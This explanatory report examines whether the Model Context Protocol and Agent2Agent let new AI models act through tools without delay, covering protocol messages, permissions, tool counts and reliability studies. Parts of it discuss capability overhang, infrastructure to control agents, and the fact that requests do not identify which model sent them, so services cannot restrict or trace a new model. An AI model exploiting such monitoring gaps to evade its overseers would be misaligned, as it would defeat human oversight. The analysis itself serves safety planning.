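# Standard tool protocols and how quickly a new AI model's abilities turn into action

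## How AI models act through tools, and the claim that the delay has gone

Standard tool protocols are open standards that let AI applications use outside software, such as calendars, databases and code repositories, through one common interface. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), MCP was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection, which left even the best models cut off from the systems where people keep their data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which followed in 2025, standardizes messages between AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks.

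When every AI application needed hand-built connections, engineers had to build them before a better model could do much outside a chat window. Some people argue that these standards have removed that delay, because the connections now exist and fit any model, so a newly released model can act in the world at once. The delay matters because it also gives people time to find out what a new model can do and prepare for it.

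### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software has to read part of the model's output as a request and carry it out.

A tool is a function outside the model, such as "send email" or "query database", that the model can request. Most tools use an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. The software around the model, called the harness, holds the model's instructions and its list of tools. In a loop, the harness passes the text to the model, checks the output for a tool request, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text before passing it all back to the model.

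Suppose a user types "Move Thursday's meeting with Jane to three o'clock." Google runs a calendar MCP server, a program that offers tools in the form MCP prescribes, and Google's *MCP Tools Reference* gives the exact format of each request. The harness sends the model the user's sentence and the list of tools, each with a name, a description in plain English and a schema, which sets out the fields a request may contain. The model has to identify the meeting before it can move it, so it first requests a tool named list_events, with Thursday as the time range and "Jane" as the search text. The harness sends this request to Google with an access token, which shows whose calendar the application may open. Google returns a list of matching events with their IDs, times and attendees. The harness adds the list to the conversation and runs the model again.

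The second output is a request for update_event. Google requires only the event's ID and leaves any omitted field unchanged. If the request changes only the start time, the server keeps the meeting's length. The request can therefore contain just an ID and "2026-12-10T15:00:00". Google's server moves the event, emails the attendees by default, and returns the altered record. The harness runs the model a third time, and the model outputs a sentence telling the user that the meeting has moved. The loop stops because this output contains no tool request.

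Of the two calls, only update_event changed anything. It is an action tool, meaning one that changes something outside the model, whereas Google labels list_events as read-only. The argument about delay depends almost entirely on action tools.

Larger jobs use the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The tool list that Codex sends to the model includes a tool for running commands on the user's computer, a web search that OpenAI's servers provide, and any tools the user has added, usually through MCP servers. A model could make hundreds of calls before it writes the message that ends its turn. In *Tool use*, from Amazon's cloud service AWS, the model's output too names the tool and other software executes it.

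The calendar server receives an ID and a time, in a request that has the same form whichever model wrote it. The claim about speed starts from this fact.

### Ability, reach and the time between them

A capability jump is a marked rise in what the newest model can do compared with the one before it. If the old model lost track when three people's calendars conflicted and the new one can find a slot for eight people, that is a modest capability jump. Reach is what a model actually does to systems outside itself, across all the places where it is used. For the scheduling model, reach would be the total number of meetings it moves across every office that uses it. That number is close to zero on the day its developer finishes training it.

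The delay between a new model gaining abilities and those abilities being used to act has four parts. Release delay is the time from when the model first exists until its developer offers it to users. Integration delay is the time needed to connect the released model to tools and adjust the software around it. Permission delay is the time until someone with authority lets the model use particular systems. Adoption delay is the time until people and organisations put the permitted model to real use.

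Permission is the part that outsiders most easily forget. Before an assistant can use Google's servers, someone must switch them on in a Google Cloud project, register the application and approve a list of scopes, which are named permissions. The calendar scopes listed in Google's setup guide allow only reading, but update_event requires a scope that allows editing. An application with only the listed scopes could find the meeting with Jane but couldn't move it until someone granted the editing scope.

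If the four parts follow one another, the total is simply their sum:

total delay = release + integration + permission + adoption

As a hypothetical example, if integration falls from three months to a day while an organisation's approval process still takes a year, the two together fall from fifteen months to about twelve. Removing one part entirely may change little if another is long. The parts can also overlap, as when a company settles permissions while the developer is still testing, and the total is then shorter than their sum.

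*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will spread at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies, divides the process differently. It separates improvements in methods and capabilities from their translation into applications and their diffusion through the economy, with "speed limits at each stage". The four-part version splits the stages after invention more finely because a tool protocol might remove one stage without affecting an adjacent one.

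### The six premises

Spelled out, the claim that the delay has gone rests on six premises:

1. A standard lets any application use any tool without new connection work.
2. Working tools already exist for actions that matter.
3. A stronger model does more with those tools, unchanged.
4. Little around the model needs rebuilding.
5. The developer releases the new model, and it inherits existing access.
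6. People put it to use at once.

The opening premise is close to what the standard's promoters promise. The Model Context Protocol project tells developers that they can "build once and integrate everywhere". *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, goes further and describes a tool that follows the standard as "instantly usable by any compliant agent". This property is called plug-compatibility, and it means that any conforming application can use any conforming tool without a connection written for that pair. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the work this should save: writing custom code for every new tool, duplicating its descriptions, and adapting to each model provider's request format.

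Premises 1 to 4 concern integration delay. If they hold, nobody has to write connections, build tools, redesign the tools for a more capable model or rework the harness. Premise 5 is meant to remove both release delay and permission delay. Its second half depends on standing permission, which is access that someone granted earlier to an application or account and that stays in force when the model inside is replaced. For example, Google's calendar server accepts credentials that the application holds, and an application with a refresh token can keep its access without asking the user to sign in again every hour. Premise 6 concerns adoption delay.

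The conclusion depends on every premise. If premise 1 is false, engineers must again connect each application to each tool. If premise 2 is false, a new model may connect quickly but still have little reach, because it can only look things up. Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. A new model might be far better than the old one at proving theorems but no better at moving meetings, in which case its reach through the calendar would not change, with or without a delay. Premise 4 fails if the new model needs fresh instructions and new tests before it works as well as its predecessor. Premise 5 fails if the developer holds the model back, or if the people who run a system insist on approving the new model separately. If premise 6 is false, the model has tools and permissions but nobody has given it any work.

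The conclusion depends on six premises, which is a lot. If each had a 90% probability of being true, and they were independent, all six would be true only about 53% of the time. Assuming independence probably makes this figure too low, because one decision can make several premises true. For example, a company that puts its new model into its own assistant, which already has tools and customers, largely satisfies premises 1, 4 and 5 at once. Whether the conclusion holds may also depend on the setting, since a hobbyist who connects an assistant to a private calendar faces few of the obstacles that a hospital would.

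Premises 1 to 4 alone would establish that integration delay has gone. This conclusion is much narrower than the claim that all delay has gone, but the two are easy to confuse.

### Where the worry comes from

Before the protocols existed, people already worried that a model's effects might suddenly exceed what they expected. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) asked how much a model could still improve through changes made after its main training. They sorted these changes into five kinds: teaching the model to use tools, better prompts, scaffolding (programs that organise the model's work, much of which people would now call the harness), ways of choosing among several attempted answers, and better data for a short further round of training.

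They compared these using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A model trained with an amount of computing C is given the improvement and scored on a test. C′ is the estimated amount of computing that a model without the improvement would need in training to reach the same score, and the gain is C′/C. One case was Toolformer, a small model trained a little further to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was above 20. The further training used about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

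Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and the further training typically cost less than 1% of the original. They estimated at the time that the computing for GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be half a million dollars, and some techniques cost a hundredth of that. Far more people could therefore improve a leading model than could train one. Davidson and colleagues concluded that a test before release gives only a lower bound on what a model may later do. They suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous.

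The numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that the papers they drew on may have chosen tests that favored the technique. They also point out that their unit doesn't work for agents, the case that matters most for reach. No amount of extra training lets an unconnected model browse the web or execute code, so there is no equivalent model to compare the connected one with.

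Toolformer is dated in some respects, since it needed extra training for its particular tools. Developers now train their models to use tools before release, and these models can use custom tools from the schema alone, although Anthropic reports that its model Claude calls a tool more reliably when training included that tool's exact schema. MCP has since given tool descriptions a common form. Improved scaffolding may not add much more. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* points out that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put a lot of effort into its scaffolds and gained little compared with waiting six months for a better model. The same commenter worries more about unexpected gains from further training, and cites the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

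The worry has also shifted from what better tools and techniques would add to a fixed model, which Davidson and colleagues studied, to what a better model will do with existing tools. Their paper touches on the second question too, since larger models often gained more from the same technique, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. A forum essay, *The Agency Overhang*, suggested that either new training methods or new scaffolding might take AI systems from fairly harmless to extremely dangerous in a short time. ("Overhang" is the forum term for ability that exists but has no outlet yet.) According to the claim about tool protocols, the outlet already exists, and the next model's arrival will trigger the change.

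*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines how "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" could serve as safeguards by shaping how agents interact with the world around them. Such systems could trace an agent's action to a person or company, govern its dealings with others, and detect or undo harm. If training an agent is like teaching someone to drive, these systems are like traffic lights and roundabouts. The paper lists MCP as an example of an interface made for agents, and says such interfaces can be used to control agents as well as give them access. For example, a service that keeps agent traffic separate from human traffic could shut agents out during an attack while people kept using it.

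Chan and colleagues do not claim that the delay has gone. They expect that unreliable behaviour, poor oversight and the lack of any recourse could hold back useful adoption, but that such barriers "may not be critical for motivated malicious actors". They also do not treat the spread of a protocol as automatic, because its value to each user depends on how many others have adopted it. A bad protocol is also hard to abandon once everybody uses it. Their example is the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks of the internet and has no built-in check on whether a network's announcements are true. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide, yet a verifiable version of the protocol has spread slowly. Chan and colleagues want better infrastructure to prepare society for more advanced agents, and their plan depends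 on some delay in which to build it.

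## What the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standardise

According to Premise 1, a standard lets any application use any tool without new connection work. This is largely true of the messages that pass between applications and tools, with exceptions for protocol versions, optional features and sign-in. But a standard mostly saves the work of connecting a new application. Replacing the model inside an application that already has its connections probably needed little connection work even before MCP.

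### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, such as Claude, ChatGPT or the code editor Cursor, and it contains the harness. The server offers the tools. Each client is a component inside the host that exchanges messages with a single server, so an assistant connected to a calendar, a database and a code repository runs three clients.

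The specification's *Architecture* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) assigns most of the responsibility to the host, which manages the model, the user's consent, the security rules and the full conversation. A server receives only the information it needs and cannot read the conversation or look into other servers. When the assistant moves the meeting with Jane, the calendar server gets an event ID and a time, but not what the user said about Jane.

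The designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they left the hard parts to the host. This makes sense because there are far more services than AI applications, and fewer companies would write a server if it had to manage conversations and consent.

### Listing and calling a tool

MCP messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an older convention for asking another program to run something. JSON is a text format that stores data in named fields. Every request includes an ID and the name of the method to run, and the response repeats the ID so the client can match the two.

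A client finds out what a server offers by sending the method tools/list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather server as its example. Slightly simplified, the request is:

```json
{ "id": 1, "method": "tools/list" }
```

The server returns its list, which here contains one tool:

```json
{ "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "tools": [ {
      "name": "get_weather",
      "description": "Report the weather in a given town right now",
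      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "location": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["location"] } } ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "public" } }
```

The host adds the tool's name, description and schema to the text that it gives the model. If the model's output then contains a request for the weather in New York, the client sends a call:

```json
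{ "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_weather",
              "arguments": { "location": "New York" } } }
```

The server runs the function and returns the result:

```json
{ "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "72°F, partly cloudy" } ],
    "isError": false } }
```

A tool's entry in the list must have a name and an input schema, and the model learns what the tool is for from the description. The server's author can add a display title, icons, an output schema, and annotations, which describe how the tool behaves (for example, that it only reads data). The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, since a malicious author could label a deletion tool as harmless.

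The plain-English description makes new tools usable without new code. With an ordinary API, a programmer reads the documentation and writes code that decides when to call each function. MCP lets the model select tools from their descriptions at run time, so the application's programmers don't need to know about each tool. If a server adds a tool, connected applications can offer it to their models the next time they fetch the server's tool list. The server may also return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

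The specification defines one way to report a faulty message and another to report a valid message whose request can't be carried out. A call to a tool that doesn't exist returns a protocol error, which the model can seldom fix. A call to book a flight for a past date returns a normal result with the error flag set and an explanation in words. The host should pass that explanation to the model, which can then correct the date and try again.

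A server can also stop partway through a call to ask the user something, such as whether to delete three files. It returns the question instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

### The revision of July 28, 2026

Until July 2026, a client that reached a server over the web had to open a session before it could call a tool. The client sent its protocol version and capabilities, the server returned a session ID, and every later request had to include that ID. This was awkward for busy services that run many identical copies of a server behind a load balancer, a system that spreads requests among the copies, because the session tied each client to the copy that had issued its ID. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post on the release candidate, operators needed routing that returned each client to the same copy and a store of session data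 that all the copies shared.

The new version has no sessions and no opening exchange. Each request contains its own protocol version and client capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it. An operator who suddenly has ten times as many users can start more copies that take requests immediately. The method and the tool's name now also appear in the request's headers, the labelled lines at the top. Equipment in front of the server can therefore count, route or block calls to a particular tool without reading the message body.

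Some tools still need information to carry over between calls. A shopping server, for example, must add each item to the right basket. Its create_basket tool can return an identifier such as bsk_a1b2c3, which the model then includes when it calls add_item. The project's developers found that this often works better than a hidden session, because the identifier is visible to the model, which can use it with several tools. However, the model must then do some of the tracking that the connection used to handle.

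Clients can now cache tool lists, which means keeping a copy and reusing it. In the weather example, "ttlMs" keeps the list fresh for 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes, and "public" lets different users share the copy. An application with a million users could fetch the list 288 times a day instead of once per conversation. Servers should also return the tools in the same order each time, because model providers can reuse their processing of a prompt that begins the same way as an earlier one, and reordering the tools would prevent this.

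One improvement that matters for action tools makes it easier for servers without sessions to ask users questions in the middle of a call. Supabase, which hosts databases, already ran its MCP server without sessions. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomed the change because a Supabase tool can now ask for confirmation before it runs a query that deletes data.

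The revision also broke existing software. Developers who relied on session IDs had to change their code. The project gave maintainers ten weeks to test the release candidate, and the official libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version on the day of release. In future, a feature must keep working for at least twelve months after the project marks it for removal.

Premise 1 therefore needs some qualification. A conforming application can use a conforming tool if they share a protocol version and the necessary features, and if someone has arranged access. The server returns an error if it and the client have no version in common, and it must return one if a request depends on an optional feature that the client has not declared. According to the release announcement, implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

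### Agent2Agent

An MCP tool is a function with defined inputs, and most calls return a single reply. A2A is for giving work to another agent, which may make its own plan, use its own tools and come back with questions. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the difference with a car repair shop staffed by AI agents. The mechanic agent uses MCP to read error codes from a diagnostic scanner and to raise the lift. When it needs a part, it uses A2A to ask the supplier's agent whether the part is in stock.

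The mechanic's software begins by reading the supplier's agent card, a public file that describes the agent. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the card normally sits at the same path on every owner's web domain, so a client knows where to look. It gives the agent's name and skills, some example requests, the agent's addresses and the message format each one accepts, and how callers must identify themselves. The client sends its question to the first listed address whose format it supports.

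The supplier's agent can answer a simple question with a single message. For longer work, it creates a task with an ID and a current state, such as submitted, working, completed, failed or rejected. A task can also pause while the agent waits for more information or for a sign-in. The agent returns the finished output, perhaps a quotation for a gearbox, as what A2A calls an artifact.

By default, the caller waits until the task ends or pauses, which suits a quick task such as a stock check. For a longer task, such as twenty minutes of research, the caller can ask for the call to return immediately, then check on the task from time to time or have the agent send a notification. It can also keep a connection open from the start and receive updates as they happen.

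The A2A project froze version 1.0, its first stable version, on March 12, 2026. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* says the new version adds signed agent cards, which let a caller verify an agent's identity cryptographically. Older software doesn't always work with 1.0, because a request without a version label counts as version 0.3 and an agent that offers only 1.0 rejects it. An agent's owner can avoid this by offering both versions. Ghumare says almost every guide from 2025, including his own, now has the details wrong.

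A2A usually connects agents that each run on a model, so a more capable model at one end can also increase what the agent at the other end gets done. If the parts supplier installs a better model, every repair shop that deals with its agent may get better service, and the shops' own agents could accomplish more, without the shops changing anything.

### Control and support

Anthropic's MCP and Google's A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding organisations. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August. Metavert's *Model Context Protocol vs A2A* dates the Agentic AI Foundation to December 2025. A2A joined it on August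 17, 2026.

Shared control probably helps adoption, because a company has good reason not to build its products on a protocol that a competitor can change at will. If competitors avoid a protocol, it cannot connect every system to every other.

MCP has clearly passed that hurdle. Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor all support it, and the release announcement reports close to half a billion downloads a month across the main libraries. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly. Better evidence comes from Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems. It reported in the same announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

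More than 150 organisations back A2A, though backing a standard can take very little effort. The protocol also has some real use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside individual apps. Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants in the same way, so that users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

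A few other standards cover jobs that MCP and A2A leave out. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google Cloud and PayPal, handles payment authorization when shopping agents deal with merchants' agents. Software projects can use the AGENTS.md format to give their conventions and instructions to any agent that works on them.

### Ten applications and a thousand services

Suppose ten AI applications each need to use 1,000 services. Without a standard, someone has to write a connection for each pair, for a total of 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 connections. With a standard, each application and each service needs one adapter, for a total of 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. In general, for M applications and N services, a standard replaces M × N connections with M + N adapters.

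The same problem arises between agents, as *The Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* points out, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. A hundred agents form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If each agent supports A2A, a hundred adapters are enough.

An adapter may well take more work to build than a custom connection, since it has to follow a general specification and handle callers its author has never seen. In the example above, the standard still saves work as long as an adapter takes less than about 9.9 times as much work as a connection (10,000 / 1,010). The advantage disappears when there are few applications and services. For example, two applications and two services need either four connections or four adapters.

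The figure of 10,000 is also somewhat unrealistic, because nobody would have built that many connections. Before MCP, a company might have connected its assistant to the thirty most popular services and ignored the rest. Much of the benefit therefore comes from connections that would otherwise never have existed, and less from saved work. Tina Schuchman, a vice president at Microsoft, wrote in the release announcement that MCP had enabled Microsoft Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications, to go "from dozens of integrations to thousands". Although this is a partner's endorsement and not a measurement, it is consistent with the arithmetic.

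However, a breaking revision to a shared protocol, like that of July 2026, can eventually require changes to all 1,010 adapters, whereas a change to one private connection affects only its two ends.

### A new application or a new model

It is easy to confuse connecting a new application with giving an existing application a new model. The arithmetic is completely different:

| Change | New connections without a standard | New adapters with a standard |
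|---|---|---|
| Add an eleventh application | 1,000 | 1 |
| Add one more service | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the model in a connected application | 0 | 0 |

The last row has zeros because the connections belong to the application. Before MCP, an assistant's programmers might have written their own calendar connection. Their code would send an event ID and a time to the calendar, whichever model had produced them. When the model's developer released a better model, the programmers could switch to it by changing the model's name in their settings. If they moved to a different developer's model, they also had to adapt the harness to that developer's format for tool requests, but only once for the whole application, not once per tool. This is an inference from how such software works, since there seem to be no measurements of how long it took to replace a model before MCP. It covers only the connections,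 and the programmers might still have had to rewrite instructions and repeat their tests.

MCP covers the link between the host and the server, but it "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models), according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The latest revision further limits MCP's role in how models are used. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) marks for removal a feature called sampling, which let a server request text from the host's model. It advises developers of servers that use sampling to connect directly to a model provider instead.

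Replacing a model already involved hardly any connection delay, so MCP cannot have removed a long one. Instead, it increases the number of tools that a new model inherits. Suppose MCP gives the assistant with thirty hand-built connections access to 1,000 services. A new model can call everything on its first day in either case, but with MCP its potential reach that day is much larger.

The standard does shorten the wait in two situations. The first is when a new model arrives inside a new product, which needs one adapter instead of the thousand connections it would once have needed. The second is when a new model can do a kind of work that earlier models couldn't. Before MCP, nobody had much reason to connect an assistant to accounting software that every available model would have used badly, so the connection work would have started only once a capable model existed. Now the accounting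 company may already have an MCP server, perhaps because customers wanted to look up invoices. The claim that the delay has gone is most plausible in this second situation, provided that the server also supports consequential actions.

### Whether a request identifies the model

A service provider might want to be more careful with a new model than with one it has dealt with for a year. A bank, for instance, might let familiar models make transfers but restrict an unfamiliar one to reading balances. The bank would need to know which model was behind each request, but neither protocol requires anyone to supply that information.

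Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every MCP request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client should normally add its name and version, which describe the application, not the model. The official Python definitions, in Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, have fields for the client's name, title, version, description, icons and website, but none for a model. The client supplies these details itself, and the protocol doesn't verify them. The specification advises servers not to base security decisions on them.

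Sampling, in which a server asks the host's model to write something, is an exception. The reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Class CreateMessageResult*, a page of documentation for the C# library. But this applies only to text that a server requests, the host is free to choose which model to use, and the feature is being phased out.

A2A goes further and makes secrecy a principle. Its agents cooperate without sharing their plans or the workings of their tools, which the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls "opaque execution". The project's Go library, documented in pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), lists every field of an agent card, and none is for the model. The card has a version number, but the provider decides what it means and need not change it when the model changes. A signature on the card helps confirm whose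 agent it is, but would remain valid if the owner replaced the model.

This design is sensible because it lets two companies' agents cooperate without revealing how they were built, and because a service doesn't have to update its software whenever a new model appears. The second reason is also why a model can be replaced quickly. The server can distinguish the new model's requests from the old one's only by their content.

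Several things follow for anyone who wants to slow down or watch the arrival of a new model:

- **Rules.** A service cannot use the standard fields to admit only models that someone has tested. It can restrict an application or an account, but those stay the same when the model changes.
- **Records.** If a service suffers a wave of strange deletions, its logs may show which applications and accounts were responsible without showing that all of them had switched to the same model the day before. Researchers who want to measure one model's reach face the same gap.
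- **Partners.** A company whose agent relies on a supplier's agent may get no warning that the supplier has changed its model, and so no occasion to test the combination again.

Both protocols let developers attach extra information to a request, and an application could include the model's name there. Doing so would be voluntary, though, and a dishonest application could name an older, more trusted model. MCP also documents a common way to attach tracing labels, which let engineers follow one operation across several systems. If the host recorded which model it used, investigators with access to both the host's and the server's logs could match the server's records to a model after an incident. This wouldn't let a service refuse an unfamiliar model in advance.

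Only the company that operates the application reliably knows which model is running, unless the model runs on its developer's servers, in which case the developer knows too. One of them has to apply any rule that depends on the model's identity, or tell whoever applies it which model is running.

### What the application still has to do

MCP leaves the developer of a host to decide which model to use, which servers to connect and which of their tools to show the model. The host has to run the loop described earlier, keep the conversation, store the credentials and decide when to stop. If two servers offer a tool called "search", the host should rename them so that the model's request goes to the right server.

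The host also largely decides whether tool calls need approval. The specification only recommends that applications ask for confirmation and that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. A host can therefore conform to MCP and still let its model call every available tool without asking anyone.

The standards don't guarantee good tools either. An MCP server must check its inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call it, but a valid tool description may still be misleading, and a valid tool may work badly. A2A has the same limitation, since an agent card lists the skills that the agent's owner claims it has.

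## What the existing tools can and cannot do

Premise 2 is that working tools already exist for actions that matter. Developers have published hundreds of thousands of MCP tools, possibly more than a million. Many don't work, and most do one small step of a job. But the premise is largely true for work people do on a computer, because a few popular servers get most of the use and some of them let a model control a browser or a whole machine.

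### How many tools there are

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 73,338 candidate MCP servers from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of servers. Stein removed duplicates and servers with no stars, which GitHub users give to mark interest, and used a language model to discard entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. The remaining 19,388 servers offered 177,436 tools in February 2026, up from about 4,900 thirteen months earlier.

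Later studies counted far more tools. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, merged seven public directories in May 2026 and counted 696,291. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found 1,328,233 by searching the source code of servers from 17 directories for the commands that register a tool.

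| Study | Where it found the tools | Servers | Tools | Tools per server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Servers' own documentation | 19,388 | 177,436 | 9.2 |
| Cohere | Directory listings | 123,069 | 696,291 | 5.7 |
| Tang and colleagues | Source code | 110,482 | 1,328,233 | 12.0 |

Cohere and Tang's team covered similar numbers of servers, so the gap between their totals is probably due to where they looked. Directories rarely list a server's tools in full, and many tools appear only in the source code. Stein's total is smaller mainly because it is older and Stein used stricter filters.

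Filters can greatly change the number of projects counted. For *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub in June 2026 and found 148,919 distinct projects that mention MCP. They then removed empty and inactive projects and kept only those with at least three stars, three contributors or 50 saved changes, which left 33,319.

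MCP's official registry, where developers list their own servers, is smaller than the large directories but growing quickly. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) counted 16,548 servers on July 14, 2026 and 24,135 on August 22, or about 195 more a day. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 in August. The two counts are compatible, since at Afsar's rate the registry would have reached Kraishan's total around August 9.

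Many of these tools do the same thing. Tang and colleagues sorted 953,172 of their tools into 58,915 capabilities, each meant to contain tools that could replace one another. Sending an email through Gmail, for example, is one capability with 18 tools. The eighteenth adds little for a new model, except as a backup if the others fail. The number of capabilities is therefore a better guide to what a model could do than the number of tools. The sorting is imperfect, however, and in a check of 200 tools, 85% were comparable with another tool in the same group.

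### How many of them work

Afsar drew 400 servers at random from part of the registry and used a program to try to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. A server passed if it completed the opening exchange that MCP used before the July 2026 revision. Earlier studies had mostly tested popular servers, or repaired broken ones first.

| Result | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
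| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The 48.8% figure covers only servers that users install on their own computers from npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar's program tests a server by launching it on the tester's machine and exchanging messages with it there, so it can't test hosted servers, which run on their owners' machines. Local npm servers are a shrinking minority of the registry. They made up 30.7% of it in August, while hosted-only servers made up 49.7% and had grown in number by 70% since July.

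The figure is also a low estimate for that minority. Some servers might have started on a second attempt. Any that had already moved entirely to the July 2026 revision would have failed too, though probably few had done so that soon. The servers that needed credentials may be among the more useful ones, because a tool that changes a real account needs access to that account. If all 53 of them worked once given credentials, the share would rise to 62%.

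The servers that did start offered 2,766 tools. Every tool had a valid schema, but most lacked the optional labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive.

Hosted servers can go offline or change. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 193 of 464 hosted servers that had answered an internet scan were unreachable about three days later. Many of these seem to have been temporary projects on shared hosting platforms, so the figure is weak evidence about servers that large companies run for their customers. Kraishan found that 51.1% of registered servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise between versions, and 4.2% had moved their hosted address to a different host under the same registry entry.

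These failures matter less than they appear to, because people use a small number of servers far more than the rest. Stein matched 3,854 servers to download records from npm and from PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. The top 13 servers in each library accounted for 79.3% of all downloads on npm and 42.9% on PyPI. Servers published by registered companies, such as Stripe and GitHub, offered about 5% of the tools in Stein's collection but received 58% of the downloads.

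As a rough illustration, if npm's 13 leading servers all work and the others work at Afsar's rate, about 89% of npm downloads would be of a working server (79.3% + 0.488 × 20.7%). The assumption about the leading servers is generous, because only 16 of 24 hand-picked, well-known servers passed when Afsar ran the same test on them, though some of the other eight may just have needed credentials.

### How much of each service the tools reach

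A working server may still offer only a small part of what the service behind it can do. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, studied official servers listed in Anthropic's catalogue in July 2025. Of the 114 whose tools they could list, 88.6% relied wholly or partly on an API that the company already had. In 92% of those that relied wholly on the API, every tool just passed the model's request to the API and returned the answer.

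The 88.6% is higher than it would be for official servers in general, because Mastouri and colleagues included only companies with a publicly documented API. The figure still shows why so many servers appeared so quickly. Companies had spent years building interfaces that let programs operate their services, and an MCP server mostly had to describe those interfaces to a model.

For 42 of the servers, Mastouri and colleagues could compare the tools with a complete list of the API's operations, such as "create a repository" or "delete a user". The median server made 19% of the operations available. The median was 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations, but only 6% for those with more than 300. The GitHub server had 51 tools for an API with over 600 operations, and the Slack server had eight for an API with over 200 methods.

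The selection favoured reading over acting:

| Type of operation | Number in the 42 APIs | Share available through a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 3,418 | 19.4% |
| Create or change | 2,679 | 10.9% |
| Delete | 867 | 6.6% |

These types are approximate because they are based on the technical form of the request, and some services use the "create" form for searches. Coverage varied more by the subject of an operation than by its type. The servers covered 73% of analytics operations, but only about 4% of operations for managing users and 3% for changing settings. An assistant with these servers could often look up last month's sales but could rarely make a colleague an administrator.

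Leaving operations out can be sensible. Models choose tools less accurately as the list gets longer, and a company may not want a model to delete accounts. But a company that changed its mind could add many of the missing operations quickly. Mastouri and colleagues wrote a program, AutoMCP, that turns an API's machine-readable description into a server with one tool per operation. Of the generated tools they tried, 76% worked at first, and 94.2% worked after the program repaired errors in the descriptions. A model that can run code and has the right credentials may not need the server, because it can write a program that calls the API directly.

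### Single steps and whole tasks

Cohere tested whether the tools could carry out the tasks that make up people's jobs. It matched each tool to the closest task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. A language model then judged whether the tool could perform that task from end to end. A tool failed if it only gave a worker information, or did one step of a process that a person still had to coordinate.

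Only 2.6% of the tools passed, or about 18,000. They covered 1,380 different tasks, about 15% of the recorded tasks that software could perform. Graphic designers had tools for 11 of the 15 tasks in their occupation that software could perform, although over a thousand tools matched just one of those tasks, generating new images with software. Of the 923 occupations, 419 had no tools.

The 2.6% is weaker evidence against Premise 2 than it seems, because the test requires a single tool to do what a model would normally do with several. The update_event tool in the earlier example moves a meeting, but managing an executive's calendar also involves searching for free times, writing to attendees and booking rooms. The tool would probably fail Cohere's test on its own, though a model could do the whole job with four or five tools like it. Cohere's own analysis supports this. The company grouped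 the tools that failed into 1,136 categories of work and called 693 of these categories "subatomic", meaning recognizable work in smaller pieces than O*NET records. Another 411 combined or cut across several recorded tasks.

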